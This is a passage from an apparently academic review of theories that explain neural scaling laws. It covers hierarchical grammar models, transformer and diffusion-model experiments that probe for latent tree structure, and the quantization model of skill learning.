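The last column of the table also gives the shape of the learning curve. Without context, there are 16 candidates for the last token. Once the learner uses the sibling, 4.7 remain on average, because the correct token is always compatible with the sibling and each of the 15 others is compatible with probability 63/255. At the next stage, the latent symbol of the neighbouring pair restricts the last token's parent to 4.7 candidates instead of 16, which leaves about 2.0 for the token itself. In an infinitely deep tree, the number of candidates for the token would approach 1.23. The excess over this limit starts at 14.8 and falls to 3.5, 0.8, 0.19 and 0.05, so it is multiplied by about f at each level.

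The logarithm of the number of possible tokens is an upper bound on the loss. When the remaining excess is small, the excess loss is proportional to it and also falls by a factor of f per level. Each further level needs m² times as many examples. Together these give

excess loss ∝ P^(log f/(2 log m)).

For the worked grammar the power is −1/2, so the scaling exponent β is 1/2, and 16 times as much data reduces the excess loss by a factor of 4. A grammar with v = 32 and m = 8 has the same f but an exponent of only 1/3, because each level takes more data to learn. The grammar's rules thus determine the exponent, which is the kind of explanation that theories of data are meant to provide.

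The loss falls in steps, and the power law describes the line through them. At the beginning, when the loss is still large, it declines logarithmically instead. Cagnetta and Wyart argue that their result reconciles two observations about language models, that specific abilities can appear abruptly at a certain scale and that the overall loss improves smoothly. The RHM does show how both can happen at once, but a grammar of depth 4 has only four steps, so the smooth line is clear only across many levels or many grammars.

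### The staircase in trained transformers

Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers with four attention layers on grammars with L = 4, s = 2, v = 24 and m = 6. For comparison, they calculated the exact loss of an ideal predictor that uses only the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 tokens, counting the one to be predicted. The transformers' loss fell in steps from one of these values to the next. For these parameters, the formula predicts that each step takes 36 times as many examples as the one before, from about 7,000 for the first latent level to about 9 million for the third. The predicted slope also matched the measured one for several other combinations of v and m. Replacing Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's update, with plain gradient descent delayed the whole curve by a constant factor but left its slope unchanged. Convolutional networks reach the deeper levels with fewer examples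 than the formula predicts.

The steps could have some cause other than a growing use of context. To check, Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers on shortened inputs. With a window of three preceding tokens, the loss went through only the first two steps, and more data did not lower it further.

To find out what the networks encode, Cagnetta and colleagues changed one part of the tree that generated an input and compared the last layer's activations before and after the change. In a symbol replacement, they replaced a latent symbol with a random one and regenerated all the tokens below it. In a rule replacement, they kept the latent symbol but drew a new string for it, which changed the tokens. A similarity of 1 between the two sets of activations means the change had no effect on them.

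At the first drop in the loss, the similarity rose to 1 for every change except a replacement of the token next to the last one, so the network was using only this neighbour. As training continued, symbol replacements began to affect the activations one level at a time, starting with the lowest. Rule replacements at the same level affected them only temporarily, and the similarity then returned almost to 1. The last layer had therefore come to represent which latent symbol generated a stretch of text and was nearly insensitive to the particular tokens. A network could also have reached the same loss by memorising longer and longer strings, but rule replacements would then have continued to change its activations.

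These results support the theory but don't prove it. The derivation assumes that a network uses a correlation as soon as the correlation exceeds the sampling noise, and Cagnetta and Wyart acknowledge that they have not proved this for gradient descent. Ren and colleagues' proof covers classification with layer-by-layer training, not token prediction.

The separation into stages also depends on how many strings each symbol can produce. In *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026) used a random grammar in which every symbol can produce every pair with some probability. A single parameter sets how unequal these probabilities are. Each tree had two levels and four tokens.

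- In dense grammars, where many pairs have appreciable probability, transformers first learned to predict the last token from its sibling, after a number of steps proportional to the vocabulary size v. They used the other two tokens only after a number of steps proportional to v³. With 48 symbols, the plateau between the two stages lasted until training had gone on for roughly a thousand times as long.
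- In sparse grammars, where each symbol has only a handful of likely pairs, the networks learned everything in one step, after a time proportional to about √v.

The threshold formula predicts a difference of this kind, since successive levels are a factor of m² apart, which is close to 1 when symbols have few strings. It doesn't explain the powers of v. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta derived the first-stage powers from a simple linear model trained with Adam. In the same model, plain gradient descent gives powers of 2 for dense grammars and 1 for sparse ones. They leave open whether the second stage depends on correlations rising above noise.

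### Do transformers carry out exact inference?

For sequences generated by a known tree, belief propagation computes the exact probability of every symbol. It works up from the tokens, calculating at each latent position how probable the tokens below would be under each possible symbol. Each calculation combines the values for the position's children with the probabilities of the rules. A second pass back down the tree brings in the tokens from other branches. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the size of the tree. Unlike a network, which receives only sequences, belief propagation requires the rules in advance.

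In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) tested whether training leads transformers to a computation equivalent to belief propagation. Their grammar had 4 symbols, a binary tree of depth 4 and rules of unequal probability. They trained four-layer transformers, in which every position can use every other, either to identify the root or to fill in a masked token. With enough data, the networks matched the accuracy of belief propagation. Their predicted probabilities also agreed closely with the exact ones, although the training targets were single symbols, not probabilities. The agreement held, with more scatter, on uniformly random sequences, which were unlike the training data.

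Stronger evidence comes from networks that Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained on data without the upper part of the tree's correlations, so that tokens depended on one another only within blocks of a chosen size. They then tested these networks on data from the full tree. Belief propagation that wrongly assumes a truncated tree loses a definite amount of accuracy on these data, and the networks lost the same amount. Two quite different methods could both be nearly perfect on familiar data, but they would be unlikely to make the same mistakes on unfamiliar data.

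During training on masked tokens, the networks' predictions agreed first with belief propagation restricted to small blocks, then with versions that covered larger and larger blocks. Unlike in the RHM, correlations in this grammar don't fall in plateaus, so learning from short range to long range doesn't require plateaus.

Inside the trained networks, each attention layer combined information over larger blocks than the one before. Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained small classifiers to recover a token's ancestors from each layer's activations. The classifiers succeeded up to about the level that matched the layer and did worse above it. Ordinary belief propagation on this tree takes eight steps, four up and four down, so it isn't obvious that four layers are enough. Garnier-Brun and colleagues therefore constructed by hand a four-layer transformer that does the downward calculation in parallel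 with the upward one, using more memory per token. This shows that four layers can do the computation but, as they point out, not that the trained networks do it the same way.

In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li used grammars without a fixed tree, which generate sentences of hundreds of tokens with local ambiguities. Parsing these sentences requires dynamic programming, which solves small parts of a problem, stores the results and combines them. Belief propagation on a tree is one such method. GPT-type transformers learned the grammars accurately. Their hidden states encoded the structure of the sentences, and their attention patterns resembled the flow of information in a dynamic programming algorithm. This resemblance is weaker evidence than matching errors, but the task is much harder. Allen-Zhu and Li also report that BERT-type models, which fill in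 masked tokens, learn very deeply nested grammars less well than GPT-type models. This is a reason for caution about Garnier-Brun and colleagues' results, which came from BERT-type networks and a tree with only four levels.

Other studies have found limits to this claim. Garnier-Brun and colleagues cite work by Khalighinejad, Liu and Wiseman, in which transformers had to find the most probable tree of a sentence and could do worse than the optimal algorithm when ambiguity was high. Cagnetta and colleagues cite experiments in which the training data fitted both a hierarchical rule and a simpler one that ignored the tree. Neither recurrent networks nor transformers consistently generalised according to the hierarchical rule. Transformers can evidently come close to exact inference when few other rules fit the data, but they do not reliably prefer rules based on trees.

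### Predicting latent symbols instead of tokens

The thresholds P_ℓ increase because the target stays at the bottom of the tree, while the latent symbols still to be learned are further and further up. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) analysed a training objective that avoids this. Some existing methods train a network to predict its own internal representation of a hidden part of the input instead of the tokens in it. If that representation already encodes latent symbols, the target moves up the tree as the network learns.

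They began with a procedure for RHM data that doesn't involve a neural network:

1. For every string of s symbols, record how often each symbol occurs at a fixed position in a neighbouring string with the same grandparent.
2. Group the strings whose recorded frequencies agree. The v·m permitted strings should fall into v groups of synonyms.
3. Replace every string by the name of its group, which makes the sequence s times shorter, and start again.

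Comparing signal and noise again gives the number of examples needed. A given string occurs in about P/(v·m) of the sequences, so its recorded frequencies have an error of about √(v·m/P). The frequencies for strings with different parents differ by about √(1−f)/m. The error equals this difference at P = v·m³/(1−f), which is the threshold P_1. After each replacement, the shortened sequences again follow an RHM with the same v, m and s. The path from string to target therefore still has three rules, so the threshold doesn't rise and the same P examples serve for every level.

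Korchinski and colleagues proved that a number of examples proportional to v·m³/(1−f), times a logarithmic factor, is enough to recover all latent symbols below the root with high probability. The depth L appears only inside the logarithm. The theorem assumes that all permitted strings are about equally common, that strings with different parents have sufficiently different frequencies, and that the grouping method tolerates small errors. In simulations with trees of depth 5, the threshold number of examples was proportional to m^(3.1 ± 0.3).

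For objectives that predict tokens, they give a requirement of about v·m^(L+1) examples. With v = 16 and m = 4, and ignoring constants, this is about 16,000 examples at depth 4 and 4 million at depth 8, whereas latent prediction needs about 1,000 at both. The 16,000 figure is lower than the 350,000 calculated above for a transformer that predicts only the last token. The lower estimate assumes that the learner can use latent symbols already found at lower levels as context, which shortens the path to the target. Masking tokens at random positions probably makes this easier, because the network then has to learn the rules everywhere in the sequence.

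Korchinski and colleagues then tested data2vec, a published method that uses two copies of a network. The student sees an input with some tokens masked and learns to predict the activations of the teacher, which sees the complete input, at the masked positions. The teacher's parameters slowly follow the student's. On grammars with L = 4, v = 16 and s = 2, the number of examples needed before a small classifier could read off the root grew roughly as m^2.8, close to the predicted m³. For an identical transformer trained to predict masked tokens, it grew as m⁵, as the formula for tokens predicts. Both networks saw the same kind of data, so the difference must come from the training objective. Because the number of examples was tied to the number of training steps, these experiments compare growth rates but don't measure how many examples the method saves.

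The explanation for data2vec is less rigorous than the theorem. It assumes that the teacher's activations contain a linear trace of every latent symbol learned so far, which Korchinski and colleagues confirmed by measurement, and that gradient descent picks up any correlation that exceeds the noise. In each round of learning, the student learns one level, the teacher absorbs it, and that level becomes part of the next target. If this is right, a single network of this type already learns level by level, so stacking several of them into an explicit hierarchy, as some researchers have proposed, would add little.

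Korchinski and colleagues motivate their work by noting that leading language models train on 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ tokens, more than 100,000 times what a child encounters before reaching adult competence. It is unknown whether latent prediction would narrow that gap for real language. In the RHM, the upper levels have exactly the same statistics as the lower ones, which keeps the threshold constant, but real language may not have that property. Korchinski and colleagues propose training data2vec and an otherwise identical next-token predictor on increasing amounts of data. They expect a large difference when data are scarce and similar representations when data are plentiful.

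## Tests for hidden hierarchy in real images and text

The learning curves in the last two sections apply to data generated by a known tree. No one can directly observe a tree behind a photograph or an encyclopedia article, so a test on real data has to be indirect. The physicist Matthieu Wyart and his co-workers devised one that uses diffusion models. They corrupt a real example by a controlled amount, use the model to reconstruct it, and examine which features have changed. If the data have a hidden tree, the changes should follow a particular pattern.

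### Adding noise and removing it

To train a diffusion model, its designers corrupt each training example in T small steps until nothing of it remains. For images, each step shrinks the pixel values slightly and adds random noise. For text, each step replaces some tokens with a mask symbol or with random tokens. A network learns to estimate the original from the corrupted version at every step. To generate new data, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise a little at a time.

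A forward-backward experiment applies the first t of a diffusion model's T noising steps to a real example, then lets the model denoise the result. At t = 0 the output is the original, and at t = T it is unrelated to the original. In 2020, Jonathan Ho and colleagues tried this on photographs of faces and concluded that a little noise changes only fine details, while a lot of noise preserves only large-scale features.

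Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, agree with the first half of that conclusion and dispute the second. They added noise to photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, and removed it with a diffusion model that receives no class labels. With little noise, a leopard remained a leopard, with slightly different eyes. With more noise, it became a wolf whose eyes, nose and ears resembled the leopard's, and in another case a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots.

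To measure this, they passed 10,000 original images and their altered versions through a convolutional network trained to classify photographs. They compared each pair's activations in each layer by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and about 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity in the final layer, which determines the class, dropped sharply at around t = T/2. In the early layers, which respond to small local features, it began to fall sooner but more gradually. Before the drop, the final layer was the most similar to the original, and after it the first layers were. Three classifiers of a different design showed the same pattern.

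### Why a tree predicts an abrupt change of class

The random hierarchy model behaves in the same way, and we can calculate why because belief propagation is exact on a tree with known rules. Sclocchi and colleagues simplified the noise by assuming that the evidence at each position gives the original token a weight of 1 − ε and spreads the remaining ε evenly over all v symbols. The belief in the original token is therefore p = 1 − ε + ε/v.

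Now consider the parent of s such tokens. The right string has weight p^s. The wrong strings have a total weight of 1 − p^s, but the grammar permits only a fraction f of them, and belief propagation discards the rest. A share g = (m−1)/(mv−1) of the permitted wrong strings are synonyms of the right one and lead to the right parent anyway. On average over random grammars, the belief in the right parent is approximately

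p′ = (p^s + f·g·(1 − p^s)) / (p^s + f·(1 − p^s)).

The same formula applies at each level up to the class. If p is 1 − δ for a small δ, errors in the string have a total weight of about s·δ. Only a fraction f of that weight survives, so the doubt about the parent is about s·f·δ. Small errors shrink on the way up when s·f is below 1, because neighbouring tokens correct them. If s·f is above 1, they grow, and in a very deep tree any amount of noise erases the class.

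In the first case there is a threshold. For s = 2, setting p′ = p puts it at p = (m−1)/(v−m). With v = 32 and m = 8, this is 7/24, which corresponds to a noise level of about 0.73. The table follows the belief in the right symbol up the tree, starting just below and just above the threshold:

| Level | Noise ε = 0.70 | Noise ε = 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tokens) | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
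| 4 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| 10 (class) | 0.92 | 0.03 |

The two noise levels have almost the same effect on single tokens, but ten levels up, the class is nearly certain at the lower one and a guess among 32 possibilities at the higher one. In an infinitely deep tree, this change in the class would be a true phase transition, a sudden jump at one noise level, but single tokens have no such threshold. At ε = 0.76, the belief in each original token is still eight times the chance level, so many original tokens survive in an example of a new class, like the leopard's spots on the butterfly.

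Sclocchi and colleagues ran belief propagation on complete grammars with these parameters, and the averaged formula very closely predicted the reconstruction of the class and the tokens. When they trained a convolutional network to classify sequences from a grammar of depth 7 and repeated the comparison of layers, the curves crossed as they had for photographs.

### Changes that come in blocks

In a tree, the tokens below a latent symbol also tend to change together when that symbol changes. Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, repeated the forward-backward experiment many times from the same starting example and recorded which tokens changed each time. They then calculated the correlation across repetitions between the changes at every pair of positions, including each position with itself. The susceptibility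 is the sum of all these correlations divided by the sum of the self-correlations. It is 1 if tokens change independently and 8 if they change in perfectly correlated blocks of eight.

At low noise the upper latent symbols never change, so only small groups of tokens vary together. At very high noise the upper symbols change in almost every repetition, so they no longer cause differences between repetitions. The class changes in some repetitions but not others only near the threshold, where long stretches of tokens then change or stay the same together. The block size should therefore peak at the class transition.

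The theory also predicts how fast the correlation length, the distance over which changes correlate, grows as the noise ε approaches its threshold ε*. Nearer the threshold, the belief takes more levels to move clearly towards certainty or chance, and each extra level makes the blocks s times longer. The correlation length therefore grows as |ε − ε*|^(−ν). For v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, ν is about 1.78, so coming ten times closer to the threshold makes the blocks about 60 times longer. Simulated sequences of 512 tokens matched this exponent well, with a peak near ε = 0.74. When Sclocchi and colleagues masked random tokens instead, as practical text models do, the peak appeared with about 30% of the tokens masked.

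The experiments on real text used a masked diffusion language model and 300 passages of 128 tokens from WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with 50 repetitions for each masked fraction. One passage described an infantry battle in the Korean War. With 10% of its tokens masked, the model returned nearly the same text, but with "tanks" in place of "food". With 50% masked, the passage still described a battle, but whole clauses had changed, and the hot weather had become a secure border. With 90% masked, it described an archaeological excavation. As the masked fraction increased, the correlation length rose to 7 or 8 tokens at about 60% and then fell, and the susceptibility peaked at the same point.

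The image experiment used an ImageNet diffusion model, with 344 starting photographs and 128 repetitions for each. Each picture was divided into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, and each patch was described by its activations in CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The susceptibility peaked at t between 0.6T and 0.7T. According to a separate classifier, the class changed at around 0.6T.

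The agreement between these two measurements is the best evidence in the study, since the theory requires the block size to peak exactly where the class changes. The rest of the match is qualitative. Nobody has measured v, m and s for text or photographs, so the theory can't predict the position or height of the peak. Text has no class labels, so there was no independent check on the transition. The correlation length in text was 7 or 8 tokens, about the length of a phrase, whereas in the simulated grammars the correlations at the peak extended across the whole sequence. The image grid has only seven patches a side, which makes it hard to tell a power law from any other gradual decline.

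### Other data that could give the same results

A sudden change of class does not require tree-structured data. Sclocchi and colleagues tested data from two widely separated Gaussian clouds in 1,024 dimensions, and the output switched from one cloud to the other at around 0.6T. But in this test, all layers of the classifier changed at about the same time, and their curves did not cross.

Sclocchi and colleagues also tested random fields whose power falls with spatial frequency as a power law, as it does in photographs. These fields have strong spatial correlations but no classes or parts. Noise hides the fine waves first and the coarse ones later, and the model redraws every wave it can't recover. The blocks of change therefore keep growing with t and are largest at t = T. A peak at an intermediate noise level is evidence against spatial correlations alone as the explanation.

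Each of these alternatives fails one test, but photographs have both classes and a power-law spectrum, and neither study tested data that combine the two without a tree. Such data might well pass. Near the transition, some repetitions would keep the original class and others would not, so all the patches that depend on the class would change together and the susceptibility would peak. The curves could also cross for a simpler reason. Early layers respond partly to colour and brightness, and broad areas of colour are coarse waves, which survive noise longest. In one example, a car became a sofa with armrests shaped like the car's headlights, which could be parts reused in a new whole or a surviving pattern of light and dark. A tree also predicts many intermediate levels, each with its own block size, and the gradual growth of the blocks towards the transition gives some support for this.

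### How diffusion models learn to compose

In these calculations the denoiser already had the rules of the grammar. Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, asked how many examples a diffusion model needs to learn the rules. Compositional generalization is the ability to produce new combinations of known parts. It is easy to check in a grammar because a new sequence either obeys the rules or doesn't.

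They trained a convolutional network on P different sequences from a random grammar, used it to generate 1,024 new ones, and counted how many obeyed the rules at each level. The network was large enough to memorise its training set, so they stopped training when the loss on held-out data no longer improved, and they checked that the outputs weren't copies. Models trained on few examples obeyed only the lowest-level rules. Models trained on more data also obeyed the rules at the next level, and so on to the top, much as the transformers in the previous section learned to predict tokens in steps.

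The number of examples needed to learn the rules at level ℓ grew as m^(ℓ+1). A level-2 rule determines how two neighbouring pairs of tokens fit together. To learn it, the network has to recognise the latent symbol behind one pair from its correlation with a token in the other. The path between them through the tree has three rules, each of which multiplies the number of examples by m. Each higher level adds one rule to the path, so the whole grammar takes m^(L+1) examples, again a power of the sequence length. With m = 4, s = 2 and 16 tokens, and ignoring constants, the four levels take 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 examples. A model trained on 100 examples would then produce groups of four tokens that are individually correct but don't fit together. The grammar has billions of sequences, so a model that has learned all the rules can generate far more sequences than it was trained on.

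For grammars of depth 2, Favero and colleagues found the same growth with m in an algorithm that doesn't use a neural network. The algorithm groups strings that occur in similar contexts, much as word2vec learns representations of words by predicting their neighbours. The diffusion models needed about as many examples as this algorithm, which suggests that both use the same correlations. As the training set grew, the diffusion models' internal activations also became insensitive to synonyms at higher and higher levels.

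They then trained diffusion models on ImageNet and on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. The generated images and texts stayed coherent over longer distances as training time and dataset size increased. The tree theory predicts this, but so do other theories. In any data whose correlations weaken with distance, long-range correlations take more examples to distinguish from sampling noise. A network that works mainly on small patches would also produce pictures that make sense only locally. Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli showed in 2024 how diffusion models of this kind can compose images from patches of different training pictures, without any hierarchy. The tree theory's much more specific prediction, the exact exponent m^(ℓ+1), can be tested only on grammars with known rules.

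### U-shaped networks and belief propagation

Many diffusion models for images use a U-Net, a convolutional network with two halves. The encoder reduces the image layer by layer to a coarse summary, and the decoder expands the summary back to full size. Skip connections carry the activations of each encoder layer directly to the decoder layer of the same resolution.

Belief propagation has the same structure as a U-Net, since its upward pass condenses the evidence and its downward pass spreads it out again. To update a token, the downward pass needs the message from the token's parent and the upward messages from its siblings. In a U-Net, skip connections can supply the siblings' messages. Song Mei built on the phase-transition study to prove in 2024 that U-Nets can efficiently approximate belief propagation on hierarchical data.

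Mei's result concerns what a U-Net can represent, but Favero and colleagues note that efficient representation doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds the solution. The failure of deep convolutional networks on grammars without local correlations is a clear warning that it may not. Favero and colleagues' own U-Nets did learn the grammars they were trained on. We don't yet know whether such a network learns belief propagation or another method with similar outputs. Comparing errors on unfamiliar data, as Garnier-Brun and colleagues did for transformers, would help settle this.

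### What a fixed tree leaves out

Context-free grammars describe the syntax of most languages fairly well, but it is unclear how much of the meaning they capture. In a tree, once a latent symbol is given, the tokens below it are independent of everything else. But a pronoun can depend on a name three sentences earlier, in a different branch. Sclocchi and colleagues acknowledge that real languages may require context-dependent latent variables, and they leave that extension of the theory to future work.

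For images, other researchers have built hierarchies from wavelets, which describe a picture by its variation at different positions and scales. The dependencies between these variables do not form a tree. Sclocchi and colleagues suggest that the choice of wavelets as latent variables may explain this, and that parts of objects, such as eyes and paws, could still form a tree. They used the layers of trained networks as a stand-in for such parts, so the level of a feature in their image experiments is the depth at which a classifier responds to it. They propose repeating the test with methods that explicitly divide pictures into objects and parts.

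## Skills with Zipf-distributed frequencies and the quantization model

The rules of a random hierarchy model are roughly equally common, which is why its learning curves are steps or staircases. Real text has a few very common elements and many rare ones. These uneven frequencies alone can produce a smooth power-law learning curve, even if the data have no hidden tree and the learner only memorises.

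### Memorising one item at a time

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed the simplest model he could find with this behaviour. Every example is a single item, such as a word, with a fixed label. The learner stores each item together with its label. It is right whenever an item comes up again and wrong whenever an item is new. If item k has probability p_k, the expected error after P examples is the sum over all items of

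p_k·(1 − p_k)^P,

the probability that item k comes up next and has never come up before.

Suppose the frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, with p_k proportional to k^(−(1+α)) for some α above 0. After P examples the learner has almost certainly seen every item with a probability well above 1/P, and has probably missed those well below it. The boundary is at about k = P^(1/(1+α)). The items beyond rank k have a total probability proportional to k^(−α), so the error is proportional to

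P^(−α/(1+α)).

With α = 1, the scaling exponent is 1/2, so four times as much data halves the error. With α = 0.1, the exponent is 1/11, so halving the error takes 2,048 times as much data.

Other frequency distributions give different curves. If there are m equally common items, the error falls exponentially, as (1 − 1/m)^P. If the frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/P. Hutter notes that models with a fixed, finite number of parameters give exponents of 1/2 or 1 with the usual loss functions, while measured exponents for large networks are below 1/2. He conjectures that any explanation of the measured values needs data of unlimited complexity, which an endless list of ever rarer items provides.

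He also tried real word frequencies, using the first 20,469 words of a book from the Calgary Corpus, a collection of files for testing compression programs. A power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well at first, but later the error fell faster than the fit because the list of words was finite. Ordinary word frequencies also have an α close to 0, where the formula stops working, since at α = 0 the probabilities of an infinite list would not have a finite sum.

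Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model". It contains no network, so it can't relate the loss to the number of parameters, and its learner never generalises to a new item. To explain neural scaling laws, a model has to replace the memorised items with something a network can apply to inputs it hasn't seen.

### Three hypotheses about skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replaced items with skills. They call the basic unit a quantum, by analogy with Max Planck's quanta of energy, and define it as an indivisible computational module that retrieves a fact, for example, or carries out an algorithm. Their theory consists of three hypotheses:

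1. Many prediction problems break down into a list of quanta, and a network has either learned a given quantum or not.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns them in order of usefulness. Larger networks and datasets therefore add further quanta from the same list.
3. The frequencies with which prediction uses the quanta follow a power law, so that the k-th quantum helps on a fraction p_k of examples, proportional to k^(−(1+α)).

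Michaud and colleagues assume the third hypothesis, which is about the data, without deriving it. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* proposes an explanation for it based on percolation theory, the branch of physics that studies how random connections join points into clusters.

To calculate the loss, Michaud and colleagues make two further assumptions. Each example relies on at most one quantum, and learning a quantum reduces the loss on its examples from b to a, with the same a and b for every quantum. After a network has learned the first n quanta, the loss is a on the examples it can handle and b on the rest, so the excess loss is (b − a) times the total frequency of the quanta beyond n. Replacing the sum by an integral gives

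excess loss ≈ (b − a)·n^(−α)/(α·ζ(1+α)),

where ζ(1+α) is the constant that makes the frequencies add up to one. Other choices of a and b give the same power, in some cases with a logarithmic correction.

The number of quanta n depends on which resource is scarce. If each quantum uses C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for N/C quanta, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α). If data are scarce, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network learns a quantum once the training set contains at least τ examples that use it. The last quantum to meet this condition has P·p_n = τ, so n grows as (P/τ)^(1/(1+α)) and the excess loss falls as P^(−α/(1+α)). This is Hutter's exponent, and his memorising learner is the case τ = 1. A larger threshold makes the curve less noisy, because the result depends less on whether a single rare example is in the training set.

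When a network sees each example only once, the number of training steps may limit how many quanta it learns. If the steps needed to learn quantum k are proportional to 1/p_k, the exponent for steps is again α/(1+α).

The following table works this out for the two values of α that appear in the experiments:

| | α = 0.4 | α = 0.083 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent for parameters | 0.4 | 0.083 |
| Exponent for data | 0.286 | 0.077 |
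| Increase in parameters that halves the excess loss | 5.7 times | about 4,200 times |
| Increase in data that halves the excess loss | 11.3 times | about 8,500 times |
| Examples that need an unlearned quantum, after 1,000 quanta | 5% | 54% |
| The same, after a million quanta | 0.3% | 30% |

The factor by which data must grow to halve the excess loss is always twice the factor for parameters. The last two rows show why progress is so slow when α is small. Most of the total frequency is then spread over an enormous number of quanta, each of which rarely comes up.

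### An experiment with 500 subtasks

To find out whether networks can behave this way, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset with known quanta. Each input has 600 bits. The first 500 are control bits, exactly one of which is 1, and its position gives the subtask number. The other 100 are random task bits. For each subtask, they picked three task bits at random, and the label is their parity, that is, whether an odd number of the three are 1. Subtask k appeared with probability proportional to k^(−1.4), so α was 0.4. The most common subtask made up about 35% of the examples, and the rarest about one in 17,000.

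They trained networks with a single hidden layer using the Adam optimizer. In one series, they varied the hidden layer from 10 to 500 units, with fresh data at every step. In another, they kept the network large and varied the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples, stopping training where test loss was lowest. They also tracked the loss over 200,000 training steps within a single run.

The loss on each subtask stayed at the guessing level for a while and then dropped steeply. The drops came roughly in order of subtask frequency. Each subtask also had an approximate network size and amount of data below which networks failed it and above which they solved it. The loss averaged over all subtasks fell smoothly, close to a power law.

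The measured exponents agree less well with the theory. The predicted exponent for training steps is 0.29, but Michaud and colleagues measured about 0.45. The time to learn a subtask was proportional to p_k^(−0.81) instead of the expected p_k^(−1), which would raise the predicted exponent only to 0.35. Part of the remaining gap may arise because the list of subtasks is finite. With 500 subtasks, going from 10 to 100 learned subtasks reduces the remaining loss by a factor of 4.1, compared with 2.5 for an infinite list.

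When they varied α, the exponent for parameters was somewhat below α for small values and above it for large ones. The exponent for data was well above the prediction when α was small. They attribute this to early stopping, since the number of subtasks that networks eventually learned grew about as P^(1/(1+α)), as predicted. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism, in which many sudden changes average to a smooth curve, more strongly than it supports the formulas.

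Theorists have since found models in which they can calculate the whole process. In 2024 Yoonsoo Nam and colleagues represented each skill as a separate function and solved the training of a simple model built from those functions. Their formulas give both the sudden appearance of each skill and the power laws for training time, data and model size. With a single fitted constant, they reproduced the S-shaped curves of a two-layer network on multitask sparse parity. In 2025 Yunwei Ren, Eshaan Nichani and colleagues studied a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent to imitate another, whose hidden units contribute with strengths that follow a power law. They proved that the network learns each of these units abruptly, at a time they can calculate, while the combined loss follows a smooth power law. The skills are independent by construction in both models, so the results don't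 show whether language has that form.

### Looking for quanta in language models

Michaud and colleagues then measured the loss of Pythia models, a family of transformers that the research group EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens of text. The models they tested had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, and they used about 10 million tokens of unseen text. For the six smaller models, the mean loss fell as a power of the number of parameters with an exponent of 0.083, close to the 0.076 that Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020. The largest model didn't fit the curve, so Michaud and colleagues left it out. With an exponent of 0.083, the loss falls by only about 38% over the whole range of sizes, and a power law is hard to distinguish from other smooth curves over such a small change. The loss also fell as a power of the number of training steps, with an exponent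 between 0.037 and 0.06, whereas an α of 0.083 predicts 0.077.

If α is 0.083, the frequencies of the quanta should fall as k^(−1.083). Michaud and colleagues tested this with a method that sorts predictions by the skill they seem to require. For a given token, the gradient lists how the loss on that token would respond to a small change in each parameter. Two predictions that use the same part of the network should have similar gradients. The steps were:

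1. Take 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicts almost perfectly, leaving out those it could simply copy from earlier in the passage.
2. Compute the gradient for each token, scale all gradients to the same length, and measure the angle between every pair.
3. Use spectral clustering, a standard algorithm for grouping items by similarity, to sort the tokens into a chosen number of clusters.

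Many of the 400 clusters had a recognisable theme. In one, the tokens were different numbers, but the model predicted each by continuing a numerical sequence. Most clusters consisted of predictions of a single token, usually for a consistent reason. Some showed no clear pattern.

The researchers then ranked the clusters by size and plotted size against rank, repeating this for many choices of the number of clusters. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the upper edge of these curves had a slope of −1.24, compared with the expected −1.08. They estimated the method's uncertainty at 0.2 or more and concluded that the two values are compatible.

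This is weak support, because the uncertainty is more than twice as large as the α that Michaud and colleagues were trying to confirm. If the slope were exactly −1.24, α would be 0.24, and halving the excess loss would take 18 times as many parameters rather than 4,200 times as many. When they applied the method to multitask sparse parity, where the true slope was −1.4, they measured about −1.1. The choice of tokens is also a problem, because the clusters contain only tokens that a small model already predicts almost perfectly, and these tokens contribute very little to the mean loss.

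### Gradual improvement

In multitask sparse parity, every example is either solved or unsolved, but the tokens a language model predicts don't divide this way. A large share of tokens have a loss close to zero, and this share is larger for larger models. The other losses are spread out, without a second peak at the level of an unlearned skill. Most of the mean loss comes from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits.

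Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on most individual tokens also fell gradually, over several model sizes, though on some it dropped sharply at one size. Borrowing terms from genetics, they call a token monogenic if its prediction depends on one quantum and polygenic if several quanta contribute. A token that improves in several stages would then be polygenic, because it benefits from quanta that networks learn at different scales.

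This reply preserves the power law but makes the theory harder to test. The derivation doesn't really need monogenic tokens. If several quanta each remove some of a token's loss, the mean loss is still a sum over quanta, and it still follows a power law as long as the k-th quantum removes an amount proportional to k^(−(1+α)). But the theory is then compatible with both a smooth curve and a sharp drop for a single token. Michaud and colleagues accept that a smooth underlying process might explain gradual improvement more simply, and they call universal discreteness probably their riskiest assumption. Even the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one trained model of each size. Training several models of each size from different random starting points would show whether the drops are real.

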